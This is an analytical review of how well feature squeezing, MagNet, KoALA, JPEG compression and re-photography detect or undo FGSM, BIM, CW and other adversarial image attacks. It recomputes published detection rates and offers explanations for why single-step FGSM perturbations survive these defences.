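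A 2-bit filter can preserve the perturbation because it has four shades: 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. It rounds a black pixel that FGSM has raised to 0.30 up to 0.33, which slightly enlarges the perturbation. Used alone, the 2-bit filter caught 61.5% of FGSM examples and 6.4% of BIM examples, while the 1-bit filter caught 100% and 97.9%.

The binary filter also permits a far lower threshold because it hardly changes clean digits. The combined MNIST detector can flag a picture when squeezing moves as little as 0.15% of the probability. The filter has neither advantage on photographs, which are full of intermediate shades. Rounding them to one bit destroys so much of the image that the 1-bit threshold on CIFAR-10 was 1.9997, almost the maximum possible score.

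### How precise the rates are

The percentages are based on few examples. Xu and colleagues made 100 adversarial images with each attack and measured detection on a random half of the whole collection. They did not list how many successful examples of each attack fell into that half, but we can calculate the totals from the reported rates, because each rate must be a whole number of examples divided by the total. For FGSM on CIFAR-10, only a total of 48 fits all the reported rates, so 20.8% is 10 of 48 examples. On ImageNet, the detector caught 23 of 53.

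These counts are inferred, but they can be checked against the overall detection rates that Xu and colleagues reported. The same reasoning applied to every attack gives 459 caught out of 543 on CIFAR-10 (84.53%) and 373 out of 434 on ImageNet (85.94%), which match the reported rates exactly.

The intervals below estimate how far chance might have moved each rate. They are calculated from the inferred counts using Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions from small samples. They do not appear in the original paper.

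| Pictures and attack | Caught | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 10 of 48 | 20.8% | 12% to 34% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 22 of 40 | 55.0% | 40% to 69% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 41 of 53 | 77.4% | 64% to 87% |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 23 of 53 | 43.4% | 31% to 57% |
| ImageNet, BIM | 29 of 45 | 64.4% | 50% to 77% |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 33 of 42 | 78.6% | 64% to 88% |

Chance probably doesn't explain FGSM's low rate on CIFAR-10, because its whole interval lies below BIM's. On ImageNet the two intervals overlap, so the order of FGSM and BIM is less certain, though FGSM's rate is still clearly below DeepFool's. The intervals account only for random variation in which images were sampled. A different network or ε could change the rates much more.

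### How the overall rate hides the gap

The detector caught about 85% of adversarial examples on colour pictures overall, but it missed most of those made with FGSM. By the inferred counts, it missed 84 of the 543 examples on CIFAR-10. FGSM produced only 48 of those 543 examples but accounted for 38 of the misses. Without FGSM, the CIFAR-10 detection rate would be 90.7%. On ImageNet, FGSM accounts for 30 of the 61 misses.

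The overall detection rate also depends on the mix of attacks. Six of the 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 were versions of CW, and they supplied 301 of the 543 examples, so the rate mostly reflects how well the detector caught CW. The same detector would have caught only about one example in five from an attacker who used FGSM alone.

Someone who read only the shorter presentations of the work could easily have missed this. In May 2017, Xu, Evans and Qi described their earlier results against FGSM and JSMA as "extremely effective" in a note titled *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*. The slides for Xu and colleagues' 2018 conference talk give detection rates by attack only for MNIST, where the rate for FGSM was 100%. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they give only the overall rates.

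### A larger retest

A detector that compares predictions depends heavily on the classifier it uses. In the 2017 note, Xu and colleagues used the 2×2 median filter with a CIFAR-10 network that classified only 78.3% of clean pictures correctly. The detector caught 95.3% of CW examples but also flagged 20.3% of clean pictures, because blurring a clean picture often changed the weaker network's prediction. Testing the detector with other networks is therefore more useful than testing it on another hundred pictures with the same network.

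Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, retested eight detectors under the same conditions. For CIFAR-10 they used the same three squeezers as Xu and colleagues, and 5.07% of clean pictures exceeded their threshold. Feature squeezing caught 29.3% of FGSM examples at ε = 8/255, 35.3% at 16/255 and 32.8% at 32/255. These rates are somewhat higher than the original 20.8%, which was measured at an ε of about 4/255, but only the 35.3% rate falls outside the original's interval, and only just.

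The results on other datasets also fit the original pattern. Feature squeezing caught about 98% of FGSM examples on MNIST, but 48% to 52% on SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs, and 23% to 24% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

FGSM was no longer the attack that feature squeezing missed most often. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing detected 29.3% of FGSM examples, but only 8.7% of BIM examples and 8.2% of PGD examples. At 16/255, it detected 0.3% of BIM examples and 0.2% of PGD examples. The order was the same on SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet.

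The budgets probably account for much of the difference. Xu and colleagues gave BIM half the budget of FGSM, while Aldahdooh and colleagues gave both attacks the same budget. In the latter's tests, feature squeezing also caught more PGD examples when the change was smaller. It caught 73.6% when the L2 size of the change was limited to 0.25, and 45.4% when the limit was 0.5. So the retest supports the claim that feature squeezing misses most FGSM examples on colour pictures, but contradicts any general claim that it misses FGSM more often than other attacks.

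Feature squeezing also detected fewer CW examples than in the original test, with rates of 44% to 68% for three versions of the attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 98% to 100% originally. Aldahdooh and colleagues set the confidence of the plain L∞ version, which was detected 56% of the time, to zero, whereas Xu and colleagues had tuned their attacks for high confidence.

### MagNet, a detector with a learned filter

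Feature squeezing uses fixed filters, while Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, had a network learn the filter. Their detector uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a simpler internal form and then rebuilds it. They trained it only on clean pictures, so it should rebuild those well and adversarial ones less well.

MagNet can test a picture in two ways. One test measures the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the picture and its rebuilt copy. The other compares the classifier's predictions on the two, much as feature squeezing does. MagNet rejects the picture if either result exceeds a threshold, which Meng and Chen set using clean pictures. Otherwise, the classifier labels a rebuilt copy instead of the original, because rebuilding may have removed any small perturbation.

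Xu and colleagues compared feature squeezing with MagNet at equal false positive rates. On MNIST, with 0.40% false positives, MagNet caught 95.6% of successful adversarial examples and feature squeezing caught 78.8%. On CIFAR-10, with 1.28% false positives, feature squeezing caught 61.9% and MagNet caught 50.5%. These rates combine all the attacks they tested, so they don't show how well MagNet detected FGSM examples.

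Aldahdooh and colleagues reported FGSM separately, using only the reconstruction error. On CIFAR-10, MagNet caught 0.7% of FGSM examples at ε = 8/255, 3.1% at 16/255 and 100% at 32/255. They explained that small changes produce reconstruction errors no larger than those of clean images. The sudden jump makes sense for FGSM because nearly all its perturbations at a given budget have the same L2 size, so their reconstruction errors are likely to cross the threshold at about the same ε.

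### The KoALA comparison

In *KoALA*, Li and Shoukry (2025) reran both detectors as baselines for a new one. KoALA uses two distance measures to compare the network's internal response to a picture with the average response for each class, and flags the picture if the two measures give different classes. All the attacks targeted a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and had a budget of 2/255.

| Detector | PGD | FGSM | CW |
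|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 100% | 5% | 14% |
| MagNet | 0% | 55% | 72% |
| KoALA (strongest version) | 71.3% | 73.5% | 68.8% |

As in the two earlier tests, feature squeezing missed the great majority of FGSM examples. Its results on CW examples differed widely, with Xu and colleagues catching at least 98% on CIFAR-10 and Li and Shoukry catching 14%.

Part of the gap may come from how the paper counts detections. Its detection rate is the share of pictures that the detector flags after the attack, among those it correctly passed as clean before. The rate also counts pictures whose label the attack failed to change. Elsewhere in the paper, an ordinary ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 46.0% under CW at this budget, so nearly half of the attacks may have failed. But failed attacks can't explain the whole gap. If 54% of the attacks succeeded and the detector flagged 14% of all the pictures,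 it flagged at most 26% of the successful attacks.

The 100% detection rate for PGD is also hard to reconcile with other results. Xu and colleagues caught 55% of BIM examples at the same budget. On CIFAR-10, a change of at most 2/255 per value has an L2 size of at most 0.43. Aldahdooh and colleagues caught 67% of PGD examples with an L2 limit of 0.31 and 45% with a limit of 0.5. A rate of about 50% would have been consistent with both studies. The ordinary ResNet-18 also still classified 45.5% of pictures correctly under PGD. If the baseline ran on a similar network, it flagged all the pictures whose labels had not changed, while the original detector flagged only 22% of failed examples on CIFAR-10.

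An unusual threshold could explain some of this, but Li and Shoukry give neither a threshold nor a false positive rate for the two baselines, in the main text or the appendices. The omission is more serious because their definition excludes clean pictures that a detector wrongly flags, so a detector with many false alarms could still score 100% on the rest.

The paper also doesn't give the number of pictures. All six baseline rates are whole percentages, while KoALA's own rates have two decimal places, such as 71.26%. The whole percentages could come from rounding or from a test on just 100 pictures. With 100 pictures, the 95% interval for FGSM would run from 2% to 11%.

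MagNet's 55% for FGSM is also puzzling, because Aldahdooh and colleagues caught only 0.7% with four times the perturbation budget. They used only the reconstruction error, so if Li and Shoukry also compared predictions, that might explain the difference. The KoALA figures add a little support for the finding that feature squeezing misses FGSM, but they are too poorly documented to overturn the earlier results for CW or PGD.

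### Copying errors in later papers

Later papers often quote the original detection rates without rerunning the detector, sometimes inaccurately. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) reports that feature squeezing detects 55% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10 and 64% on ImageNet, but those are the original rates for BIM. The two attacks are closely related, so the mislabeling matters little. However, the comparison omits the lower rates for FGSM.

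A more serious error appears in a comparison table in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, 2025). The table gives feature squeezing a detection rate of 99.6% for FGSM on ImageNet, but Xu and colleagues reported 43.4%, with 30 of 53 examples missed. The table also lists 20.8% for FGSM on CIFAR-100, which Xu and colleagues never tested. That is their CIFAR-10 figure, which the table gives correctly one row higher. The entries for DeepFool, CW and JSMA all match the original paper, so the ImageNet figure is probably a mistake rather than a new experimental result.

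## Why comparing predictions can miss FGSM

Feature squeezing can miss an adversarial picture in two ways. The simplified copy may still fool the model, so the prediction barely changes. Or the model may label the copy correctly, but with probabilities that change too little to pass the detection threshold.

The low detection rates for FGSM on colour pictures have three possible explanations. FGSM may change a picture too much for a mild filter to undo. It may push the picture too far past the decision boundary for a small disturbance to bring it back. Or it may leave the model so unsure of the wrong label that filtering can change the prediction only slightly. Xu and colleagues suggested only the first, but they also reported how confident the model was and how often each filter restored the correct label, so their results can be used to test all three.

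### The size of the perturbation

The size explanation fits FGSM well, since its perturbations on CIFAR-10 had a larger L2 size than those of any other attack except the ones that change a few pixels drastically. The explanation fits BIM badly, as a comparison with the L∞ version of CW shows.

| Pictures and attack | L∞ size | L2 size | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.016 | 0.863 | 20.8% |
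| CIFAR-10, BIM | 0.008 | 0.368 | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CW (next class) | 0.012 | 0.446 | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CW (least likely class) | 0.014 | 0.527 | 100% |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 0.008 | 3.009 | 43.4% |
| ImageNet, BIM | 0.004 | 1.406 | 64.4% |
| ImageNet, CW (next class) | 0.006 | 1.312 | 97.9% |
| ImageNet, CW (least likely class) | 0.010 | 1.909 | 100% |

When CW targeted the least likely class, its perturbations were larger than BIM's by both measures on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The detector caught all of those CW examples but missed 45% of the BIM examples on CIFAR-10 and 36% on ImageNet. Size alone therefore can't explain why the detector missed BIM examples, and it is a doubtful explanation for FGSM too.

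A larger perturbation from the same attack can be harder to detect by comparing predictions. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ran PGD against 14 CIFAR-10 networks. They then made six mild changes to each picture, including a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and faint random noise, and scored how stable the label and confidence were. The AUROC for telling attacked pictures from clean ones fell from 0.829 at a budget of 2/255 to 0.726 at 8/255. With random noise as the only change, it fell from 0.583 to 0.061. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the noise changed predictions less for attacked pictures than for clean ones.

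A larger budget also lets PGD move a picture further past the decision boundary, so these results don't show whether the perturbation's size or the distance past the boundary made the difference. A better comparison holds the budget fixed. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, argued that a network's gradient is noisy, meaning that it fluctuates between nearly identical pictures. They smoothed it by averaging the gradients of 20 copies of the picture, each with different random noise added. With the same budget of 15 grey levels out of 255, the resulting examples survived rotation, noise, blurring and JPEG compression better than ordinary ones. A filter can therefore undo one perturbation more easily than another with the same L∞ limit.

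### Depth past the boundary

In its basic form, CW stops just across the decision boundary, while FGSM and BIM use their whole perturbation budget. If a filter changes every image by about the same amount, it should restore the correct prediction more often for examples near the boundary than for those far past it.

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) supports the link between an image's distance from the decision boundary and its resistance to noise. Ordinary adversarial images lay very close to the boundary. When the attacker also optimised the images to keep their wrong label under random noise, they lay farther from the boundary, and a second attack needed more steps to push them into another class.

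Kalita and Singh measured depth in logits and proved how it limits a filter. Their measure is the margin, the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. For every classifier and every filter, the filter can change the label only if the margin is at most √2 times the Euclidean length of the change in the logits. Suppose the wrong class has a logit of 6 and the true class has 2, a margin of 4. The smallest change that produces a tie lowers the first by 2 and raises the second by 2, and its length is √(2² + 2²) = 2.83, which is 4/√2. Any shorter change leaves the wrong class ahead.

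Xu and colleagues measured the model's accuracy after each filter. With the 2×2 median filter on CIFAR-10, the model correctly classified 38% of the FGSM pictures, 56% of the BIM pictures, and 84% to 86% of the pictures from the L∞ version of CW. These figures include pictures that had never fooled the model, including 15 of the 100 FGSM pictures. If the model still classified those 15 correctly after filtering, the filter corrected 23 of the other 85, or 27%. The table gives the same estimate for other attacks, using the next-class versions of CW.

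| Attack | Restored on CIFAR-10 | Restored on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27% | 21% |
| BIM | 52% | 28% |
| DeepFool | 83% | 69% |
| CW (L∞ version) | 84% | 75% |
| CW (L2 version) | 87% | 79% |

The estimate for FGSM would be too low if the filter spoiled some of the 15 pictures on which the attack had failed. Even if it had spoiled all of them, it would have restored only 38 of 85 on CIFAR-10, or 45%, still below the 52% for BIM. The filter least often undoes the two attacks that use their whole budget, as the depth explanation predicts.

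A different defence gave an even larger contrast. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged each ImageNet picture by a random amount, at most about 10%, and added black borders of random widths to fill the remaining space. They tested 5,000 pictures that the Inception-v3 network classified correctly before any attack. DeepFool and CW both cut its accuracy to zero, and the defence restored it to 98.3% for DeepFool and 96.9% for CW, but the results for FGSM were much worse.

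| FGSM budget (out of 255) | Correct without resizing | Correct with resizing | Estimated share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 48% |
| 5 | 31.1% | 54.5% | 34% |
| 10 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 29% |

The last column adjusts for failed attacks in the same way. FGSM fooled the network on about two-thirds of the pictures at every budget, so a larger step produced almost no new successes, but it made the successes harder to undo. This fits the idea that the extra budget moves a picture deeper into the wrong class, although the perturbation also grew.

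### Whether iterative attacks overfit

Xie and colleagues had another explanation. They argued that an iterative attack fits its perturbation so closely to one network that even slight resizing breaks it, whereas a one-step perturbation is cruder and transfers better. But both of their iterative attacks are also designed to find small perturbations, so their experiment can't separate the effect of taking many steps from the effect of stopping early.

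Taking many steps does not seem to make a perturbation fragile. BIM takes many steps and still uses its whole budget, and on ImageNet the median filter restored 28% of its pictures, compared with 75% of those from the L∞ version of CW. If many steps made a perturbation fragile, the two rates should have been about the same.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well perturbations carry over between networks. They attacked each of six ImageNet networks with FGSM and with a five-step version of BIM at the same budget, then tried the perturbed images on the other five. The five-step attack carried over better in 22 of the 30 pairings. All eight exceptions were attacks made on one of the two VGG networks and tried on a network of another design. Taking more steps doesn't generally make a perturbation fragile, so overfitting is a weaker explanation than depth for the gap between FGSM and CW.

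### What "deep" has to mean

The depth explanation also has a problem, because the filter undid CW much more often than FGSM even though it usually had to move the logits further to do so. Xu and colleagues tuned CW for high confidence, so its examples went past a near-tie between two classes. On CIFAR-10 the model's mean confidence was about 98% for the L∞ version of CW, 95% for BIM and 85% for FGSM. A confidence of 98% implies a logit margin of at least 3.9, while 85% is possible with a margin of only 1.7.

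Depth can still explain the results if it means distance in pixel values. The straight line from an adversarial picture back to its original must cross the boundary, so the picture can't be further past the boundary than the L2 size of its perturbation. On CIFAR-10 this gives a maximum depth of 0.288 for the L2 version of CW, 0.368 for BIM, 0.446 for the L∞ version of CW and 0.863 for FGSM. Xu and colleagues did not measure the actual depths, which could be smaller. BIM's maximum is lower than that of the L∞ version of CW, so depth can explain the BIM result only if BIM's examples reached a larger share of their maximum depth than CW's did.

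When a short perturbation produces high confidence, the logits also change steeply over that distance, so removing part of the perturbation can undo most of its effect. Removing part of an FGSM perturbation seems to undo little of its effect. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the network misclassified pictures about as often with a budget of 2 as with a budget of 10, which suggests that many FGSM pictures would stay misclassified even if a filter removed four-fifths of the perturbation.

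### A simple model of rounding

On CIFAR-10, rounding to 5-bit colour caught none of the FGSM examples. A simple model shows why rounding can fail against a small change to every pixel. All the values that round to the same shade form a cell, and a change survives rounding only if it crosses the cell's edge. *Provable Adversarial Detection* uses the gaps between prime numbers as cells. At one of its settings, the largest change that rounding can remove is about 0.0018, less than half a grey level in an 8-bit picture. The cells of 5-bit colour are much wider, at about 0.032 (1/31).

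Suppose pixel values are spread evenly within cells of width w, and an attack raises each value by ε, where ε is less than w. A value crosses the edge only if it started within ε of it, which has a probability of ε/w. Its rounded value then jumps by w. The average change after rounding is therefore

(ε/w) × w = ε

Rounding preserves the average shift but makes it uneven, so some values jump by a large amount and others don't change. For FGSM on CIFAR-10, ε was 0.016, so about half the values would jump by 0.032. Among 1,000 values, about 496 would jump, for a total of 16, the same as 1,000 shifts of 0.016.

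A linear classifier adds up its inputs, so the uneven jumps mostly average out. If it gave equal weight to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the total shift would be about 55 times the standard deviation of the noise that rounding adds. The model therefore predicts that rounding will hardly ever undo FGSM. After the same allowance for failed attacks, 5-bit colour restored 2 of 85 FGSM examples on CIFAR-10, and 4-bit colour restored 6.

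The flat-boundary model fails for CW. If the boundary were flat, noise from rounding would be about as likely to push a picture away from it as towards it, so rounding should restore at most half the examples of any attack. But 4-bit colour restored 84% of the examples from the L2 version of CW and 69% of those from the L∞ version, both targeting the next class.

One possible reason is that CW finds narrow regions. On CIFAR-10, 4-bit rounding moves a picture about 1.07 in total, 3.7 times the length of CW's L2 perturbation. If the boundary were flat, only the part of that movement straight towards the boundary would matter, typically about 0.02. In a narrow region, movement in thousands of other directions could also take the picture outside. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) considers regions as narrow as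 a thin cylinder reaching towards the original picture, and explains that noise is likely to defeat an attack whose successes are scattered.

Measurements of the boundary's shape give some support to both views. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the boundary is closest in adversarial directions and further away in random ones, which fits a flat boundary. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), a plotted slice of the region around a PGD example looks like everything on one side of a flat surface. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) found that pictures fully escaped an adversarial region only when the noise was considerably stronger than the original perturbation. The rounding noise was that strong compared with CW's perturbation, but it was also 2.9 times as long as BIM's, yet 4-bit colour restored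 only 23% of the BIM examples.

The model also fails when pixel values are spread unevenly, as in the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST. It does not apply to median smoothing either, which depends on neighbouring pixels.

### Low confidence in the wrong label

The detector's score measures how much probability moves between classes. When the model is less confident in its prediction, the predicted class has less probability to lose. The example below uses the model's mean confidence in the wrong label on ImageNet, which is 64% for FGSM and 99.7% for BIM. It assumes that squeezing gives the same result in both cases, and the other probabilities are invented.

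| Prediction | Wrong class | True class | All others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before squeezing, unsure | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.08 |
| Before squeezing, confident | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1.79 |
| After squeezing, both | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | – |

For the unsure prediction, the score is 0.54 + 0.50 + 0.04 = 1.08. Squeezing restores the correct label, but the score is below the ImageNet threshold of 1.2128, so the detector accepts the picture. For the confident prediction, the score is about 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.20 = 1.79, and the detector flags the picture. The calculation treats the other 998 classes as one. If probability also moved among them, both scores would be higher.

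Squeezing has to move about 61% of the probability between classes to pass the threshold. If all of that comes from the wrong class, its probability has to drop from 0.64 to below 0.034 in the unsure case, but only from 0.997 to 0.39 in the confident one.

Low confidence makes detection harder but not impossible. If squeezing had instead given the true class 0.98, the wrong class 0.01, and all the other classes combined 0.01, the unsure prediction would have scored 1.56. JSMA examples appear to follow this pattern. On CIFAR-10, the model's mean confidence in them was 40% to 43%, but the median filter usually restored the correct label, and the detector caught more than 80% of them.

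DeepFool is a fairer comparison because, like FGSM, it changes almost every pixel. On CIFAR-10, the model's mean confidence was 73% for DeepFool examples and 85% for FGSM examples, but the detector caught 77.4% of the DeepFool examples and 20.8% of the FGSM ones. High confidence doesn't guarantee detection either. On ImageNet, the model was almost certain of its wrong labels for BIM examples, but the detector missed more than a third of them.

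The restoration rates also limit how many of the misses low confidence can explain. On CIFAR-10, the median filter alone missed 81.2% of FGSM examples and restored the correct label in only about 27% of all FGSM examples. Even if every example with a restored label went undetected, those would make up only about a third of the misses. In at least about two-thirds of the misses, the filter failed to restore the label.

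Kalita and Singh's results also support this. As PGD's budget grew, the classifier became more confident in its wrong predictions on the attacked pictures, which should have allowed those predictions to change more. The AUROC of the consistency score fell anyway, so the greater confidence did not offset whatever else the larger budget changed.

Retests with equal budgets give conflicting evidence about which effect is stronger. Aldahdooh and colleagues caught FGSM more often than BIM or PGD, as expected under the depth explanation. Li and Shoukry reported a higher detection rate for PGD than for FGSM, which would fit the confidence explanation if their poorly documented baseline is right.

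### An experiment to separate the explanations

Xu and colleagues' attacks also differed in their targets, which may have affected detection. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label would do, while CW and JSMA aimed at a chosen one. The three untargeted attacks had the three lowest detection rates on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In all seven comparisons on colour pictures, the detector caught examples aimed at the least likely class at least as often as those aimed at the next class. An untargeted attack may tend to end on a similar class, such as "dog" for a cat, which the simplified picture still resembles. A new experiment should therefore use the same wrong class for every version of a picture.

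A comparison of attacks should hold the size of the perturbation fixed. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) did this by comparing FGSM, its iterative version, DeepFool and CW at five matched levels of L2 size. Even when size is matched, confidence and depth can still vary together.

One way to separate depth from size and confidence is to make many adversarial versions of each picture, changing every value by exactly ε so that all versions have the same L∞ size and the same L2 size. Using different numbers of steps, different random starts and Wu and colleagues' averaged gradients should produce examples at different depths. The experimenter can estimate each depth by running a minimum-distortion attack from the adversarial picture back to the true class. The main test compares detection rates among examples with the same ε and nearly the same confidence, say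 85% to 90%, but different depths. If the detection rate falls as depth rises, size and confidence can't be the whole explanation.

Confidence is easier to vary alone, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number changes it without changing any label or moving the decision boundary. For each divisor, the experimenter would set a new threshold from clean pictures and test the same adversarial pictures again. If low confidence hides FGSM, its detection rate should rise as smaller divisors raise the model's confidence. A third comparison would vary ε while holding depth and confidence fixed, to measure the effect of perturbation size.

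Each group would need more than the 48 successful FGSM examples used to calculate the original CIFAR-10 rate. For an 80% chance of finding a difference between detection rates of 20% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 300 examples.

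## JPEG compression and re-photography

The filters in feature squeezing work on single pixel values or small groups of pixels. JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns and discards much of the finest detail. As a defence, a program compresses each incoming picture, decompresses it, and classifies the result. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) gave a reason to expect this to work. Nearly all collections of training pictures consist of JPEG files, and an attack probably moves a picture away from anything JPEG would produce, so compressing it again might move it back.

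### How JPEG removes detail

JPEG compression has five steps.

1. The program converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. It stores the colour channels at a lower resolution, because people notice brightness more.
3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform. This expresses the block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from a flat shade to a fine checkerboard. Each pattern gets a number, called a coefficient.
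4. It divides each coefficient by an entry in a quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number.
5. It packs the whole numbers into a file without losing anything more.

Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, identify the reduced colour resolution and the rounding as the steps that lose information. The program divides each coefficient by a table entry and rounds the result to a whole number. To decompress the picture, it multiplies that number by the same entry. With an entry of 11, a coefficient of 30 becomes 2.73, rounds to 3, and comes back as 33. With an entry of 50, a coefficient of 4 becomes 0.08, rounds to 0, and is lost.

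The entries in JPEG's quantization table are larger for fine patterns, which people see less well. A quality setting from 1 to 100 scales the whole table, and lower settings give larger entries and smaller files.

### How much of an FGSM perturbation survives

FGSM changes each of the 64 pixels in a block of a grey picture by +ε or −ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and ε is on that scale for the rest of this section unless it is written as a decimal. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of the block's pixels, and the squares of its weights add up to 1. If the 64 signs were uncorrelated, the shift in each coefficient would therefore have a standard deviation of exactly ε.

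If a coefficient starts on a multiple of its table entry and shifts by less than half that entry, JPEG compression rounds it back to the same multiple. The next table gives half the entry for two patterns, calculated from the JPEG standard's example table for brightness and the scaling rule most software uses.

| Pattern | Entry in the standard | Half the entry at quality 75 | Half the entry at quality 10 |
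|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest change from left to right | 11 | 3 | 27.5 |
| Finest checkerboard | 99 | 25 | 127.5 |

At quality 75, a typical shift of 4 is enough to change the slow pattern but far too small to change the checkerboard. With ε = 16, the slow pattern almost always changes, and so does about one checkerboard coefficient in eight. At quality 10, a typical shift is too small to change either pattern at either budget, though about one slow coefficient in twelve changes with ε = 16.

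Real gradients are correlated between neighbouring pixels, so the 64 shifts are not all about the same size. Unless clipping interferes, their squares still add up to 64ε², so correlation only moves the perturbation from some patterns to others. For example, if all 64 signs agree, the whole perturbation goes into the flat shade, which shifts by 8ε. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Distillation*, measured FGSM perturbations on ImageNet and found them spread almost randomly over all 64 patterns. JPEG removes the fine part of such a perturbation but leaves much of the coarse part.

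The example also overstates how well the defence works, because most coarse coefficients don't start on a multiple of their quantisation table entry. A coefficient that is already near the midpoint between two multiples needs only a small change to round to the other one. As with rounding to fewer colours, few coefficients change but each changes by a large amount, so the average shift remains. The example fits fine coefficients better, because they are usually close to zero in a clean photograph, and zero is a multiple of every entry.

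Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding the JPEG coefficients twice, which works only if the defender controls the camera. The camera rounds every coefficient before an attacker can alter the picture, and the defender rounds again with the same table afterwards. The attack can't shift any coefficient by more than 8ε, so table entries larger than 16ε erase the whole perturbation. On 100 ImageNet pictures, rounding both times gave an average accuracy of 91% over six attacks, compared with 56% when the defender rounded only after the attack. Rounding only after the attack gave 13% for FGSM, 35% for BIM, and between 61% and 86% for DeepFool and three versions of CW. Ordinary JPEG at quality 90 restored only 5% of the FGSM pictures.

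### Small and large budgets

Dziugaite and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 75 against FGSM, using the ImageNet validation pictures and an older network called OverFeat. The network classified 58% of the clean pictures correctly. The last column below is the share of the lost accuracy that compression recovered, calculated as the gain from compression divided by the loss from the attack.

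| ε | Accuracy after FGSM | After FGSM and JPEG | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

They also checked whether JPEG works merely by disturbing the picture. For ε = 1, they took the changes that compression made to each attacked picture, shuffled them among the pixels, and added them to the same picture. Accuracy fell from 23% to 7%. The shuffled changes were as large as the real ones, so JPEG's benefit at this ε depends on which pixels it changes and in which direction.

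### Printing and photographing adversarial pictures

A camera alters a picture in more ways than JPEG compression does. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* describes an experiment in which researchers printed clean and adversarial pictures side by side on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5X phone. They held the phone by hand in normal indoor light, without carefully controlling the angle or distance. Software used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photo and crop out the pictures, which the Inception v3 network then classified.

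The main measurement was the destruction rate, here the share of successful adversarial pictures that the network classified correctly again in the photo. For each attack and budget, the researchers used 102 random pictures (the average case) and 102 pictures chosen to suit the attacker (the prefiltered case). The network had classified every prefiltered picture correctly when clean, and wrongly with at least 80% confidence after the attack. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, and a version of BIM that aims at the class the network considers least likely. Each cell gives the average case first and the prefiltered case second.

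| ε | FGSM | BIM | BIM, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1%, 49.5% | 71.7%, 80.8% | 82.1%, 93.1% |
| 4 | 46.7%, 32.4% | 52.4%, 77.5% | 90.3%, 91.9% |
| 8 | 33.3%, 14.6% | 52.1%, 64.7% | 86.3%, 88.9% |
| 16 | 12.5%, 5.1% | 40.4%, 60.0% | 72.2%, 87.5% |

FGSM had the lowest destruction rate in every row in both cases. Some of the gaps could be due to chance. At ε = 4 in the average case, the published accuracies imply about 45 successful FGSM examples and 63 successful BIM examples, so chance could easily produce a gap of six percentage points. Chance could not explain the gap between 5.1% and 60.0% in the prefiltered case at ε = 16, where each rate comes from at least 90 pictures.

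A low destruction rate matters to an attacker only if the attack succeeds often enough in the first place. In the average case at ε = 16, BIM was the stronger attack before printing, with 28.4% of its pictures classified correctly and 36.3% for FGSM. In the photos, the network classified 49.0% of the BIM pictures and 36.4% of the FGSM pictures correctly. At ε = 4, though, BIM was still slightly stronger after photography.

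The researchers then applied simpler changes by computer to 1,000 pictures attacked with ε = 16. FGSM examples again survived best, and those aimed at the least likely class survived worst. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of FGSM and BIM examples. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80% or 90% of the examples from the iterative attacks.

### Subtle co-adaptations

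At all four budgets, prefiltering for pictures on which the network is confidently wrong lowered the destruction rate for FGSM but raised it for both iterative attacks. The increase was unexpected because such pictures should be harder to restore.

The paper's explanation is that iterative attacks reach very high confidence by making "subtle co-adaptations". Each step adjusts the perturbation to the values that earlier steps produced, so the result depends on many pixels keeping precise values relative to one another, which a camera doesn't preserve. FGSM takes only one step, so it can't make such adjustments.

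BIM may also lose examples because some of its steps cancel out, leaving a smaller perturbation. But this doesn't explain why selecting confident mistakes at the same budget made BIM examples more fragile. Wu and colleagues made hardier perturbations by averaging gradients, which also supports the paper's explanation. They made these examples on one network and measured the destruction rates on another, so the result combines survival with transfer. It still suggests that the examples are fragile because they depend on fine, unstable details of the gradient.

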